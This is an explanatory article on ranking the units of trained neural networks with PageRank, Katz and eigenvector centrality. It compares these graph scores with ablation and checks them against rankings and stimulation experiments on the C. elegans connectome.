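# PageRank-style ranking of the units a trained neural network depends on

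## Neural networks as directed graphs, and what it means to depend on a unit

PageRank scores the nodes of a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. A node scores highly when other high-scoring nodes point to it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin published the method in 1998 as a way to order web pages, with pages as nodes and hyperlinks as arrows, and Google built its search engine on it. PageRank is one of a family of scores called centralities, which are calculated from the graph alone.

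An artificial neural network is also a set of nodes joined by arrows. So one can run PageRank or a related algorithm on a trained network and test whether the top-ranked nodes are the ones whose removal would change what the network does.

The idea behind PageRank is older than the web. In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz proposed an index of social status that counted a person's indirect ties as well as the direct ones. Shepelyansky and Zhirov (2010) applied PageRank to the connections of a brain model in *Towards Google matrix of brain*. Kandiah and Shepelyansky (2013) then ranked the neurons of a real animal, a millimetre-long worm, in *Google matrix analysis of C.elegans neural network*.

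### Units, weights and layers

A unit is any element of a network that one could rank. It is usually a single artificial neuron, but sometimes it is a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers treat as a single element.

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner (2024), in *LLM-Rank*, write this as f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights, b the bias and σ the fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation, which it passes to other units. Training adjusts the weights and biases. They don't change after training, while the activations vary with the input.

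The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a neuron with a bias of 0.5 receives 3 through an excitatory (positive) weight of 1, and 2 through an inhibitory (negative) weight of −2. The total is 3 − 4 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. If the second input falls to 1, the total and the activation both rise to 1.5.

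Designers arrange neurons in layers. In a feedforward network, each layer sends its activations only to later layers, so no path leads back to its starting neuron. A recurrent network has loops, so a neuron's activation can affect the same neuron later, either directly or through other neurons. The worm's nervous system is recurrent. Some of its connections, called gap junctions, run both ways, so each forms a loop between two neurons.

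The standard transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, has no loops in the graph of a single forward pass. As Hoffmann and colleagues describe it, the text enters as lists of numbers, a series of blocks transforms them one after another, and a final layer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each step feeds only later steps. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again on the longer text, so its output reaches its input only as text, outside the graph of any one pass.

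### From a network to a table of numbers

Take a feedforward network of four units: an input A, two hidden ReLU units B and C, and an output D. A connects to B with weight 2 and to C with weight 1. B connects to D with weight 1, and C connects to D with weight 3. All biases are zero. If A is 1, then B is 2, C is 1, and D is 1×2 + 3×1 = 5.

The adjacency matrix of this network is a table with one row and one column per unit:

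| | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to B** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to C** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to D** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A unit's in-strength is the sum of the absolute values in its row, and its out-strength is the sum of the absolute values in its column. B has in-strength 2 and out-strength 1, while C has in-strength 1 and out-strength 3.

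Hoffmann and colleagues follow the convention of putting senders in the columns. *CoNNect* (2025), a paper on shrinking networks, puts them in the rows. Using a table that follows one convention in a formula meant for the other reverses every arrow and changes the ranking.

For a layered network, the table is mostly zeros. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its six nodes give a table of 36 entries, of which only eight can be nonzero. Removing a unit from the graph means deleting its row and column. In the network itself, this deletes the weights into and out of the neuron.

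But the table omits the biases and σ. If A is −1 in the four-unit network, both hidden units output zero, so removing B or C changes nothing, yet the table is the same as before. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, is even harder to fit in. It multiplies activations by other activations, so there is no fixed weight to record, and Hoffmann and colleagues left the attention operation out of their graph.

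Any network can be drawn as a more general graph. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a graph of components, with an arrow wherever one component's output enters directly into another's computation. A component can be as large as a layer or as small as a neuron. The arrows have no weights, so anyone who wants a weighted ranking has to supply them.

### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

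Most scores in the PageRank family come from multiplying the adjacency matrix by a list of numbers, one per unit. In the resulting list, each unit's number is the weighted sum of its senders' old numbers. In the four-unit network, a list with 1 at A and 0 elsewhere is (1, 0, 0, 0). One multiplication gives (0, 2, 1, 0), a second gives (0, 0, 0, 5), and a third gives only zeros because the last unit has no outgoing edges. The first two multiplications reproduce the network's activations here because both ReLUs are on.

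If the graph has a loop, the numbers need not reach zero. In a graph of two units, suppose P sends to itself and to Q with weight 1 each, and Q sends to P with weight 2. Repeated multiplication starting from (P, Q) = (1, 1) gives (3, 1), (5, 3), (11, 5), (21, 11), (43, 21). The ratio of P to Q approaches 2 to 1, and each step comes closer to doubling both numbers.

If we start from (2, 1), the next list is (4, 2), which is twice the first. A list x that the matrix A only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector of A, and the factor λ, here 2, is its eigenvalue, so Ax = λx. Effects die out as they go round the loops if the largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1, and can grow without limit if it is above 1.

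If a unit's score should depend on the scores of its senders, and theirs on the scores of their own senders, then no unit can be scored first. An eigenvector can serve as a ranking because it solves this circular problem with a set of scores that are consistent with one another. *Key Node Ranking in Complex Networks* describes them as voting scores, in which a link from a high-scoring node counts for more. P's score is twice Q's under this method.

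Eigenvector centrality doesn't work on a feedforward network. Multiplying any list of scores by the network's adjacency matrix a few times turns every score to zero, so the only eigenvalue is zero and the eigenvectors don't give a useful ranking. Katz centrality and PageRank avoid this by giving every node a baseline score.

### Dependence and ablation

A network depends on a unit to the extent that removing or altering the unit changes the network's output. The usual test is ablation, which means running the network without the unit's contribution and measuring the difference. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) traces the method to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which a behavioural deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps produce the behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, treats worse performance after ablation as a reasonable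 definition of importance.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes the two usual ways to take a unit away. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Other researchers add random noise to the activation or replace it with the unit's activation on a different input.

The choice of replacement value can change both the size and the direction of a unit's measured effect. In the four-unit network with A at 1, zero ablation of B lowers the output from 5 to 3. If A is 1 half the time and 2 the other half, B averages 3, and mean ablation with A at 1 raises the output from 5 to 6. Zero is the simpler choice, but *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that it is especially likely to push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use.

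A definition of dependence must also specify which inputs count and what to measure. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, measure perplexity, a standard gauge of how badly a language model predicts a text. Their score for a set of ablated neurons is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after ablation to perplexity before, so a score of 1 means that perplexity has risen tenfold.

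### Receiving much, affecting much, and being indispensable

People who call a unit "important" may mean that it receives a lot, that it affects a lot, or that the network can't work without it. Of the two hidden units in the four-unit network, B receives more (2 against 1), but C affects the output more. With A at 1, removing C lowers the output by 3, while removing B lowers it by 2.

Now suppose the network answers yes or no, and any output above 1 means yes. The output is 3 without B and 2 without C, so the answer is still yes in either case. The network can do without either hidden unit, but not without both. It also can't do without A, whose in-strength is zero.

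Ordinary PageRank gives high scores to nodes that receive a lot through their incoming edges, and reversing every edge gives high scores to nodes that send a lot. Kandiah and Shepelyansky describe the top nodes of the two rankings as the most popular and the most communicative, respectively. The reversed ranking is closer to measuring how much a unit affects the network, though a unit can send strongly to places that have little bearing on the output. Neither ranking tests whether another unit could take over a unit's role.

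Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that a network depends on. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents ablation as the test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, but a negative result shows only that the component is unnecessary while everything else stays intact. If units B and C can substitute for each other, removing either one leaves the behaviour unchanged, even though the network needs at least one of them. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where the other strings can cover for one missing player but nobody can cover for the whole section.

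*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the same point for an idealised model. It compares ablation with activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a component's activation from one run into another. If several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, patching in any one of them flips it, but removing any one of them may not.

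Something like this seems to happen in large models. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter language model for the capital of France while zeroing three neurons one after another, until all three were off. With one neuron zeroed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%. With two, the probability fell to 46%, though "Paris" was still the top answer. With all three, it fell to 0.0005%, and some 30,000 tokens ranked higher. They attributed the collapse to the combined loss of the three neurons. But they always zeroed the third neuron last, so the demonstration by itself can't rule out that zeroing only that neuron would have had the same effect.

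### The case for a ranking from the graph alone

If ablation measures dependence directly, a small network can be studied by ablating every unit, without using the graph. This is impractical in a large network because each ablation needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate node. At a thousand passes per second, ablating all of them would take a month. The number of passes also grows with the number of prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that patching k components on n examples takes on the order of n times k passes.

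Testing combinations of units takes far more computation than testing units one at a time. A network of N units has 2^N possible sets of units to remove, which is 16 for the four-unit example and about 10^84 for the 279 neurons in Kandiah and Shepelyansky's worm graph. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, notes that finding important groups by ablating all combinations is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a very small network that played an arcade game, but still sampled combinations instead of trying them all. They had good reason to test combinations, since removing one element at a time had given them biased results.

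A ranking makes the search manageable. Qin and colleagues first sorted neurons by how much noise in the input changed their activations. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity had risen tenfold. For N neurons, this takes at most N tests. But it can miss a pair of neurons that matter only together if either ranks low, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the ranking.

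A score from the graph is one candidate for that first step, and it is quick to compute. Hoffmann and colleagues ranked and pruned the neurons of a three-billion-parameter language model in under a minute. Attribution patching, the method that Kramár and colleagues set out to improve, is a strong alternative. It uses gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each activation) to estimate the effect of altering every node, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The advantage of a ranking from weights alone is that it needs no prompts. This is also the main reason to distrust it, because a ranking from fixed weights cannot reflect how dependence varies with the input.

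There is some evidence that a network's connections reflect how much it depends on each unit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed single units from a trained classifier. Some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none, and the distribution of a unit's incoming weights gave some indication of how much it mattered. Incoming weights cover only a unit's immediate senders, whereas Katz centrality and PageRank also count the senders' senders, and so on back through the network.

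## How PageRank and related scores are computed

*Spectral Ranking* (2009), a general theory of PageRank and its relatives, credits the eigenvector method to Edmund Landau, John Seeley and Claude Berge. It credits Katz with the idea of damping, which makes long routes count for less.

### Eigenvector centrality

Eigenvector centrality gives every unit a starting score of 1, then repeatedly multiplies the list of scores by the adjacency matrix A, as in the previous section. If no weight is negative, the scores after one round are the in-strengths. The second round weights each sender by its in-strength, and each later round weights it by its score from the round before.

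*Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017), a review, explains why the ratios between scores settle by writing the starting list as a sum of eigenvectors. In the network of P and Q from the previous section, the eigenvalues are 2 and −1, with eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, −1). The starting list (1, 1) is two thirds of (2, 1) minus one third of (1, −1). Each round doubles the (2, 1) part but only flips the sign of the (1, −1) part. After ten rounds, the (2, 1) part is 1,024 times as large as at the start and effectively determines the ranking alone.

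A matrix can have many eigenvectors, and some have negative or complex entries, which make poor scores. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius proved between 1907 and 1912, gives conditions under which exactly one eigenvector, up to scaling, has only positive entries. No weight may be negative, and every node must be reachable from every other by following edges. The positive eigenvector's eigenvalue is the spectral radius.

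The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated multiplication will find this eigenvector. Suppose P sends only to Q, with weight 1, and Q sends only to P, with weight 4. Starting from (1, 1), the scores for P and Q become (4, 1), (4, 4), (16, 4) and so on, so the ratio of P's score to Q's alternates between 1 and 4 and never converges. The positive eigenvector is (2, 1), but finding it requires another method, such as solving Ax = λx directly.

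Trained networks usually violate the condition on negative weights, which a later section covers. Feedforward networks also violate the condition on reachability because no path leads from a later layer to an earlier one.

### Why it fails without loops

Powers of the adjacency matrix describe longer paths. Each entry of A² adds up all two-step paths from one unit to another, counting each path as the product of its weights. In the four-unit network of the previous section, the only nonzero entry of A² is the one from the input to the output, 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. Entries of A³ do the same for three-step paths, and here they are all zero.

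*A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (Csikos, 2026) gives the general argument that every eigenvalue of A is zero when the network has no loops. A path in a loop-free network of n units can't visit any unit twice, so it has at most n − 1 steps, and Aⁿ contains only zeros. If x is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then Ax = λx, and so Aⁿx = λⁿx. The left side is zero and x is not, so λ must be zero.

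An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a list that the matrix turns into zeros. In the four-unit network, the only such lists without negative entries give the output the whole score and leave the other three units tied at zero.

Some units can still score zero in a network with a few loops. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, ranked elite families in fifteenth-century Florence, treating a son who married into another family as a vote for that family's status. Twelve families scored zero, but only six of them had received no sons-in-law. The Bischeri, for example, took a son-in-law from the Guadagni, who had taken one from the Fioravanti, but the Fioravanti had received none, so all three scored zero. In a recurrent neural network, input units with no incoming connections would score zero for the same reason, as would any later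 units fed only by them.

### Katz centrality

Giving every unit a baseline score avoids these zeros, and is equivalent to adding up paths of every length. Katz (1953), in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, imagined a group whose members each name the people who really know what is going on. He assumed that each link works with the same probability α, independently of the others, so a chain of k links works with probability αᵏ. The matrix of total influence is then

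T = αA + α²A² + α³A³ + …

Multiplying T by αA produces the same series without its first term, so αAT = T − αA. Rearranging gives (I − αA)T = αA, and therefore

T = (I − αA)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With α = 1, the series is simply A + A² + A³ + … and its sum is (I − A)⁻¹ − I. With senders in the columns, the sum of a unit's row in T is its receiving score, and the sum of its column is its sending score. Nobody has to compute the powers one by one, because solving a set of linear equations gives the scores directly.

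Katz tried this on an invented group of six people. The most popular person had four votes, the runner-up had three, and a third person had two, which came from the other two. With α = ½, the person with two votes came first with a score of 13, and the two more popular people scored 12.6 and 11.4. Two people whose only votes came from each other scored 1 each.

If the graph has loops, the series has infinitely many terms and converges only if α is below 1 divided by the spectral radius. (A later section covers networks in which it diverges.) As α rises towards that limit, long paths count for more and the Katz ranking approaches the eigenvector ranking. In the original network of P and Q, the limit is ½. If each unit has a baseline of 1, P's score is 1.5 times Q's at α = 0.25 and 1.9 times Q's at α = 0.45, approaching the eigenvector ratio of 2.

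In a feedforward network, the series has no nonzero terms beyond the length of the longest path. Any value of α therefore works, as Bonacich and Lloyd point out for one-way relations. Setting α = 1 means long paths aren't discounted. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) uses this value by default whenever the spectral radius is below 1. With α = 1, the receiving and sending scores of B and C in the four-unit network equal their in-strengths and out-strengths, respectively. The entry of T from the input to the output is 5, which is also the network's output when the input is 1.

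The choice of α can reverse a ranking. In one of Bonacich and Lloyd's examples, two nodes feed a third, which feeds a fourth, which feeds a fifth, all with weight 1. With a baseline of 1, the third node scores 1 + 2α, the fourth 1 + α + 2α², and the fifth 1 + α + α² + 2α³. When α is below ½, the scores fall from the third node to the fifth. When α is above ½, they rise, and the fifth node ranks highest. In a deep network, a large α tends to rank late layers higher in a receiving score, because more paths end there.

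### PageRank

In Katz centrality, a node with many outgoing edges can raise the scores of many other nodes. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* treats this as a weakness, since an important node could promote any group of nodes just by linking to them. PageRank limits this effect by dividing a fixed amount from each node among its targets, so each target receives less as the node adds links.

The first step is to divide each column of the adjacency matrix by its sum. If P is the resulting matrix, an entry of P is the probability that a random walker standing at the sender moves to the receiver. The walker follows an edge with probability d, the damping factor, and otherwise restarts at a node drawn from a restart distribution v. The PageRank scores s are the shares of time that the walker spends at each node in the long run:

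s = dPs + (1 − d)v

A node with no outgoing edges has a column of zeros, which can't be divided by its sum. Ermann, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2014), in *Google matrix analysis of directed networks*, use the standard fix, which lets the walker jump from such a node to any node with equal probability. This matters for feedforward networks because their output units have no outgoing edges.

In the four-unit network, two thirds of the walkers at the input move to B and one third move to C. All walkers at these two hidden units move to the output, and walkers at the output spread evenly over all four units. With d = 0.85 and uniform restarts, the scores are 0.138 for the input, 0.215 for B, 0.176 for C and 0.471 for the output. B scores higher than C because it receives more walkers from the input.

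Uniform restarts also satisfy the conditions of the Perron–Frobenius theorem. The walker can jump from any node to any other in one step, so every entry of the combined matrix is positive and there is exactly one ranking for any original graph. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) therefore describes PageRank as a natural generalisation of eigenvector centrality. Restarts also speed up the calculation. Ermann and colleagues note that every eigenvalue except the largest is at most d in absolute value. With d = 0.85, the error shrinks by at least 15% in each round, and at most about 0.03% of it remains after 50 rounds.

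The restart distribution doesn't have to be uniform. *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014), a survey of applications, contrasts global rankings, which use nearly uniform restarts, with personalised ones, which restart at or near chosen nodes. A personalised ranking measures importance relative to those nodes. For a neural network, an obvious choice is to restart at the input units or the output.

### Reversed PageRank

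Reversed PageRank is the same calculation with the direction of every edge reversed. Ermann and colleagues report that researchers tried this on the web in 2003, and that the name CheiRank dates from 2010. In the four-unit network, with the same damping and uniform restarts, C has a reversed PageRank of 0.225 and B has 0.167. This order matches the ablation results in the previous section.

One has to reverse the edges before normalising. If one normalises first and then transposes the matrix, each row sums to 1, so a list of equal scores solves the equation and every unit ties. Bonacich and Lloyd found a version of this mistake in a standard textbook on social networks.

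The two directions can give almost unrelated rankings. Ermann and colleagues measured how strongly PageRank and CheiRank scores go together, where a value near zero means they are unrelated. The value was 4.08 for the English Wikipedia of 2009, so articles that received many links tended to send many as well. It was −0.034 for the Linux kernel, in which the nodes are procedures and the edges are calls between them.

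*Plant-wide Fault and Disturbance Screening Using Combined Transfer Entropy and Eigenvector Centrality* (Streicher and Sandrock, 2019) traces faults in chemical plants to their source, a problem quite like finding the units a network depends on. The nodes are measurements such as temperatures and flows, and the edges estimate how much information passes from one measurement to another. The method ranks nodes by their outgoing edges because it is meant to find causes. When Streicher and Sandrock disturbed the cooling water temperature in a simulated plant, the measurement closest to the disturbance ranked first by a wide margin. This is encouraging for reversed rankings, although finding where a disturbance enters a system is easier than predicting what would happen if a component were missing.

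### Damping in a layered network

Substituting the PageRank equation into itself again and again turns it into a sum over paths, much like the Katz series:

s = (1 − d)(v + dPv + d²P²v + d³P³v + …)

In a loop-free network, the sum has no terms beyond the length of the longest path if the walker restarts on reaching a node with no outgoing edges. Ermann and colleagues describe an extreme case, a network of the first billion whole numbers in which each number links to its divisors other than 1 and itself. Every link at least halves the number, so chains are short and the sum has only 29 terms. They conclude that this network has a unique ranking even with d = 1.

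The same holds for a feedforward neural network, so damping there is optional. Damping also reduces the weight of long paths. A path of k steps keeps a fraction dᵏ of its weight, so with d = 0.85, a twelve-step path counts for about 14% of what it would without damping. On the web, this loss reflects the fact that people stop following links, but a trained network doesn't lose 15% of its signal at each step beyond what its weights remove.

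In a chain of thirteen units where each feeds only the next, removing any one cuts the output off from the input, so the network depends on all of them equally. Reversed PageRank with restarts at the output and d = 0.85 gives the output about seven times the score of the input, which is twelve steps back. With uniform restarts, the input instead gets nearly six times the score of the output, because walkers start all along the chain and move back towards the input. Restarting at the output with no damping correctly gives all thirteen units the same score.

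### What normalising throws away

The random walk is unreliable even without damping. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden ReLU units, p with weight 1 and q with weight 3, and the output y receives p with weight 3 and q with weight 1. All biases are zero. If x = 1, then p = 1 and q = 3, so y = 1×3 + 3×1 = 6. Each hidden unit contributes 3, so removing either one halves the output.

A walker leaving x moves to p with probability 1/4 and to q with probability 3/4. A walker going backwards from y moves to p with probability 3/4 and to q with probability 1/4. So PageRank ranks q well above p and reversed PageRank ranks p well above q, while ablation shows no difference between them.

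| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Share of walkers going forward from x | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share of walkers going back from y | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight from x | 1 | 3 |
| Weight to y | 3 | 1 |
| Product of weights along the path | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in output after removal | 3 | 3 |

The weights into y do not affect the forward walker. From p it can only go to y, so it moves there with probability 1 whether the weight of that edge is 3 or 300. At 300, p would contribute 300 to the output and q still only 3, but the forward walker would still go to q three times as often as to p. Likewise, the weights out of x do not affect the backward walker. Normalising keeps the relative sizes of the edges that leave a node but discards their overall scale, so a node passes on exactly what it receives whether its outgoing weights are large or small.

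Multiplying the forward and backward shares happens to fix this example, because the product is 0.25 × 0.75 for both units, but it doesn't work in deeper networks. Suppose two separate routes run from x to y, each through two hidden units, and every weight is 1 except for a 10 between the two hidden units on one route. At x = 1, that route contributes 10 to the output and the other contributes 1. But half the walkers take each route in either direction, so the product of the shares is the same for every hidden unit and the 10 has no effect on it.

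Unnormalised path products keep the scale. The products along x–p–y and x–q–y are 1×3 and 3×1, which match the contributions of p and q. In the deeper example the products are 10 and 1, which are also correct. Katz centrality with α = 1 also uses unnormalised weights, but in each direction it gives p and q unequal scores even though they contribute equally. The receiving scores are 1 for p and 3 for q, and the sending scores are 3 for p and 1 for q. A unit's contribution is the total weight of all paths from the input to the unit, multiplied by the total weight of all paths from the unit to the output. Both totals are entries of the matrix T.

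One-directional scores are also suspect because they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network. Tripling the weight into p and cutting the weight out of it to a third leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because a ReLU unit with no bias then outputs three times as much and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. After this change, p has the same weights as q, so the difference between their scores under either walker disappears. The path product is 3 before and after the change.

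Streicher and Sandrock normalise so that their rankings don't depend on the units of measurement for connection strength, and so that edge weights are on the same scale as restart probabilities. On the web, normalising stops pages from gaining influence by adding links. In a neural network, though, a unit with large outgoing weights can have a larger effect, which the ranking is supposed to detect.

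Adding up path products also takes little computation. A network with twelve fully connected hidden layers of 100 units has 100¹², or a trillion trillion, paths from a single input to a single output, but one sweep forward through the layers gives the total weight of the paths from the input to each unit, and one sweep backward gives the total from each unit to the output. These totals equal the true contributions only where every ReLU along the paths is on.

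## Rankings of the worm and fly wiring diagrams

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have used electron microscopes to map nearly all the connections between them. Such a map is called a connectome. The worm's sensory neurons detect touch and chemicals, its motor neurons drive the muscles, and its interneurons carry signals between other neurons. Most neurons come in left and right pairs, such as AVAL and AVAR, which form the AVA pair.

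A connectome contains less information about each connection than the weights of an artificial network do. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but often not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. But experimenters can stimulate or remove single neurons in a living worm and check a ranking against the results.

### PageRank in both directions

Kandiah and Shepelyansky ranked 279 of the worm's neurons, using 2,990 links, a damping factor of 0.85 and uniform restarts. They set the weight from one neuron to another to 1 if the first has any chemical synapses onto the second, however many, and added 1 in both directions for a gap junction. Each weight is therefore 0, 1 or 2, and inhibitory connections count the same as excitatory ones. Data on signs now exist, and Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) used them in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans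 neuronal network* to search for recurring patterns of excitation and inhibition.

In the worm, PageRank and reversed PageRank were almost unrelated. Their correlation, by the measure from the previous section, was 0.125, close to the Linux kernel's and far below Wikipedia's. Sensory neurons tended to rank high on PageRank and low on reversed PageRank, while motor neurons did the opposite. The top twenty neurons on PageRank included four sensory and three motor neurons, and the top twenty on reversed PageRank included no sensory and ten motor neurons.

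A few neurons ranked high on both PageRank and reversed PageRank. The AVA pair took the first two places in each ranking. The AVB pair came third and fourth on reversed PageRank, and one of that pair, AVBL, came thirteenth on PageRank. Both pairs are command interneurons, which collect signals from many other neurons and control the motor neurons that make the worm crawl. When Kandiah and Shepelyansky combined the two rankings, in effect ordering neurons by the worse of their two ranks, the AVA and AVB pairs took the first four places.

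In another change to the normalisation, Kandiah and Shepelyansky divided each neuron's score by its total incoming weight. This removed these interneurons from the top, leaving mainly sensory neurons at the head of the PageRank list and mainly motor neurons at the head of the reversed one.

### Influence, and a conflict over direction

Masuda, Kawamura and Kori (2009), in *Impact of hierarchical modular structure on ranking of individual nodes*, had already ranked the worm's neurons with a score that they call influence. A neuron has high influence if it sends strongly to other influential neurons and receives little itself. The influence v of neuron i is

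vᵢ = (wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + …) / kᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and kᵢ is the in-strength of neuron i. Multiplying each neuron's influence by its in-strength gives reversed PageRank without restarts, up to an overall scale.

Suppose neuron J sends to neuron K with weight 3, and K sends to J with weight 1. The formula gives J three times the influence of K. A PageRank walker can only go back and forth between the two, so they get equal scores whether it follows the connections forward or backward. Influence therefore keeps some information about scale that PageRank discards.

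Masuda and colleagues found it difficult to decide from biology which score is more appropriate. If a neuron adds up its inputs linearly, influence may be better. PageRank may be better if a neuron responds to one input at a time, selects each input equally often in the long run, and neurons don't differ much in how active they are. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, which seems to favour influence, but influence only makes sense if every neuron can reach every other, so it doesn't suit a feedforward network. In the worm, the largest group that meets this condition has 274 neurons.

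Masuda and colleagues weighted connections by the number of synapses and gap junctions. These are the average scores for each class of neuron:

| | Influence | Reversed PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory neurons | 0.0092 | 0.0066 |
| Interneurons | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
| Motor neurons | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |

Masuda and colleagues' result contradicts that of Kandiah and Shepelyansky, who found motor neurons near the top of reversed PageRank and sensory neurons lower down. Masuda and colleagues' result is the one to expect, since signals enter at the sensory neurons and leave through the motor neurons. Kandiah and Shepelyansky's cruder weights probably don't explain the difference, because Masuda and colleagues got much the same results when they ignored the number of synapses. Influence is based on a neuron's outgoing connections, while ordinary PageRank should be based on its incoming ones. Yet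 three sensory neurons in Masuda and colleagues' top ten for influence are also in Kandiah and Shepelyansky's top twenty for ordinary PageRank.

A likely explanation is that Kandiah and Shepelyansky's table had its rows and columns swapped, which would exchange the two rankings. Their written definition puts senders in the columns, as their formula requires, so the swap would have to be in the data. This isn't certain, because the two papers also treat restarts differently.

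Whatever the cause, the AVA pair would lead both rankings. Arnaudon, Peach and Barahona (2019) point out in *Scale-dependent measure of network centrality from diffusion dynamics* that these two neurons have the most incoming and the most outgoing connections in the worm. A researcher who checked only whether the top neurons were known to be important could miss that every arrow pointed the wrong way.

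Arnaudon and colleagues' own score shows when direction matters. They release a pulse at one neuron and let it spread through the graph like heat. At nearby neurons, the level briefly rises above its final value, and they use the time of this peak as the distance from the first neuron. A neuron is central if it is close to many pairs of neurons that are far from each other. Raising the time limit extends the score from a neuron's importance within its neighbourhood to its importance in the whole network.

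With an early stop, the AVA pair ranked first in the original, reversed and undirected graphs. With a late stop, the top neuron in the original graph was FLPR, a sensory neuron. The RIM pair, which the paper classes as motor neurons, ranked first in the reversed graph, and PVT and AQR were the most central in the undirected graph. The choice of direction hardly affects which neurons seem best connected, but it can completely change which seem important to the network as a whole.

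Reversed PageRank helps find units that affect others, but it favours neurons near the start of the signal's path. In an artificial network it would likewise tend to favour the input units, which we already know the network depends on. A score that requires a unit both to receive and to send signals, such as Kandiah and Shepelyansky's combined ranking, is more useful for finding important units in the middle. It also gives the same result if someone swaps the matrix's rows and columns by mistake.

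### What would count as success

The AVA neurons matter to the worm; stimulating them makes it reverse, for example. But identifying them is weak support for PageRank, because counting connections identifies them too. Agreement with known biology is also easy to find after the fact, since a researcher can adjust the link direction, weights and normalisation until familiar neurons rank highest.

A stronger test would fix the ranking first, then remove neurons whose effects nobody has yet measured, and see whether the ranking predicts the damage better than a count of connections does. The count is a serious alternative to the ranking, but the two are not equivalent. In Masuda and colleagues' data, a neuron's out-strength correlated at 0.36 with its reversed PageRank, or 0.71 on a logarithmic scale. Removing neurons that the two measures rank differently would help show which one predicts damage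 better.

Betzel, Seguin and Puxeddu (2025), in *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience*, argue that maps of single neurons make this kind of test possible. It is unclear what a step along a path represents in a map of whole brain regions, but in a connectome each step is a set of countable synapses. Experimenters can therefore check a claim that a neuron is a hub or a bottleneck by recording from it or perturbing it. None of the three worm rankings above came with such a test. Kandiah and Shepelyansky compared theirs with the neurons' positions and known types, and left physiological function to future work with physiologists.

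### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) analysed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the worm's wiring, and suggested that the analysis should help predict the results of experiments that stimulate neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues carried out such experiments on a large scale in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023).

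They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. This gave measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. At least 11% of these effects were inhibitory.

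Unlike ablation, stimulation measures how much a neuron can affect others, rather than whether the worm can function without it. But stimulation is a good test of scores like reversed PageRank and Katz centrality, which are also meant to measure effects along all paths at once.

The wiring predicted these effects poorly. Randi and colleagues found no response in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, using a separate statistical test for the absence of an effect rather than counting every unclear case as a non-response. To account for indirect paths, they simulated the network using connection strengths from the connectome and signs from gene expression. Pairs with stronger simulated responses tended to respond more strongly in the worm, but overall the simulation fit the measurements worse than predicting the average response for every pair would have (an R² below zero).

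Randi and colleagues also fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without allowing any connections that are absent from the connectome. The fit improved but was still poor, so unknown strengths and signs were only part of the problem. Another reason is that a neuron can also affect neurons it has no synapses with, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when it was stimulated. In mutant worms that lack much of this chemical signalling, three of these responses shrank or vanished, and the wiring predicted the measurements somewhat better across the whole network.

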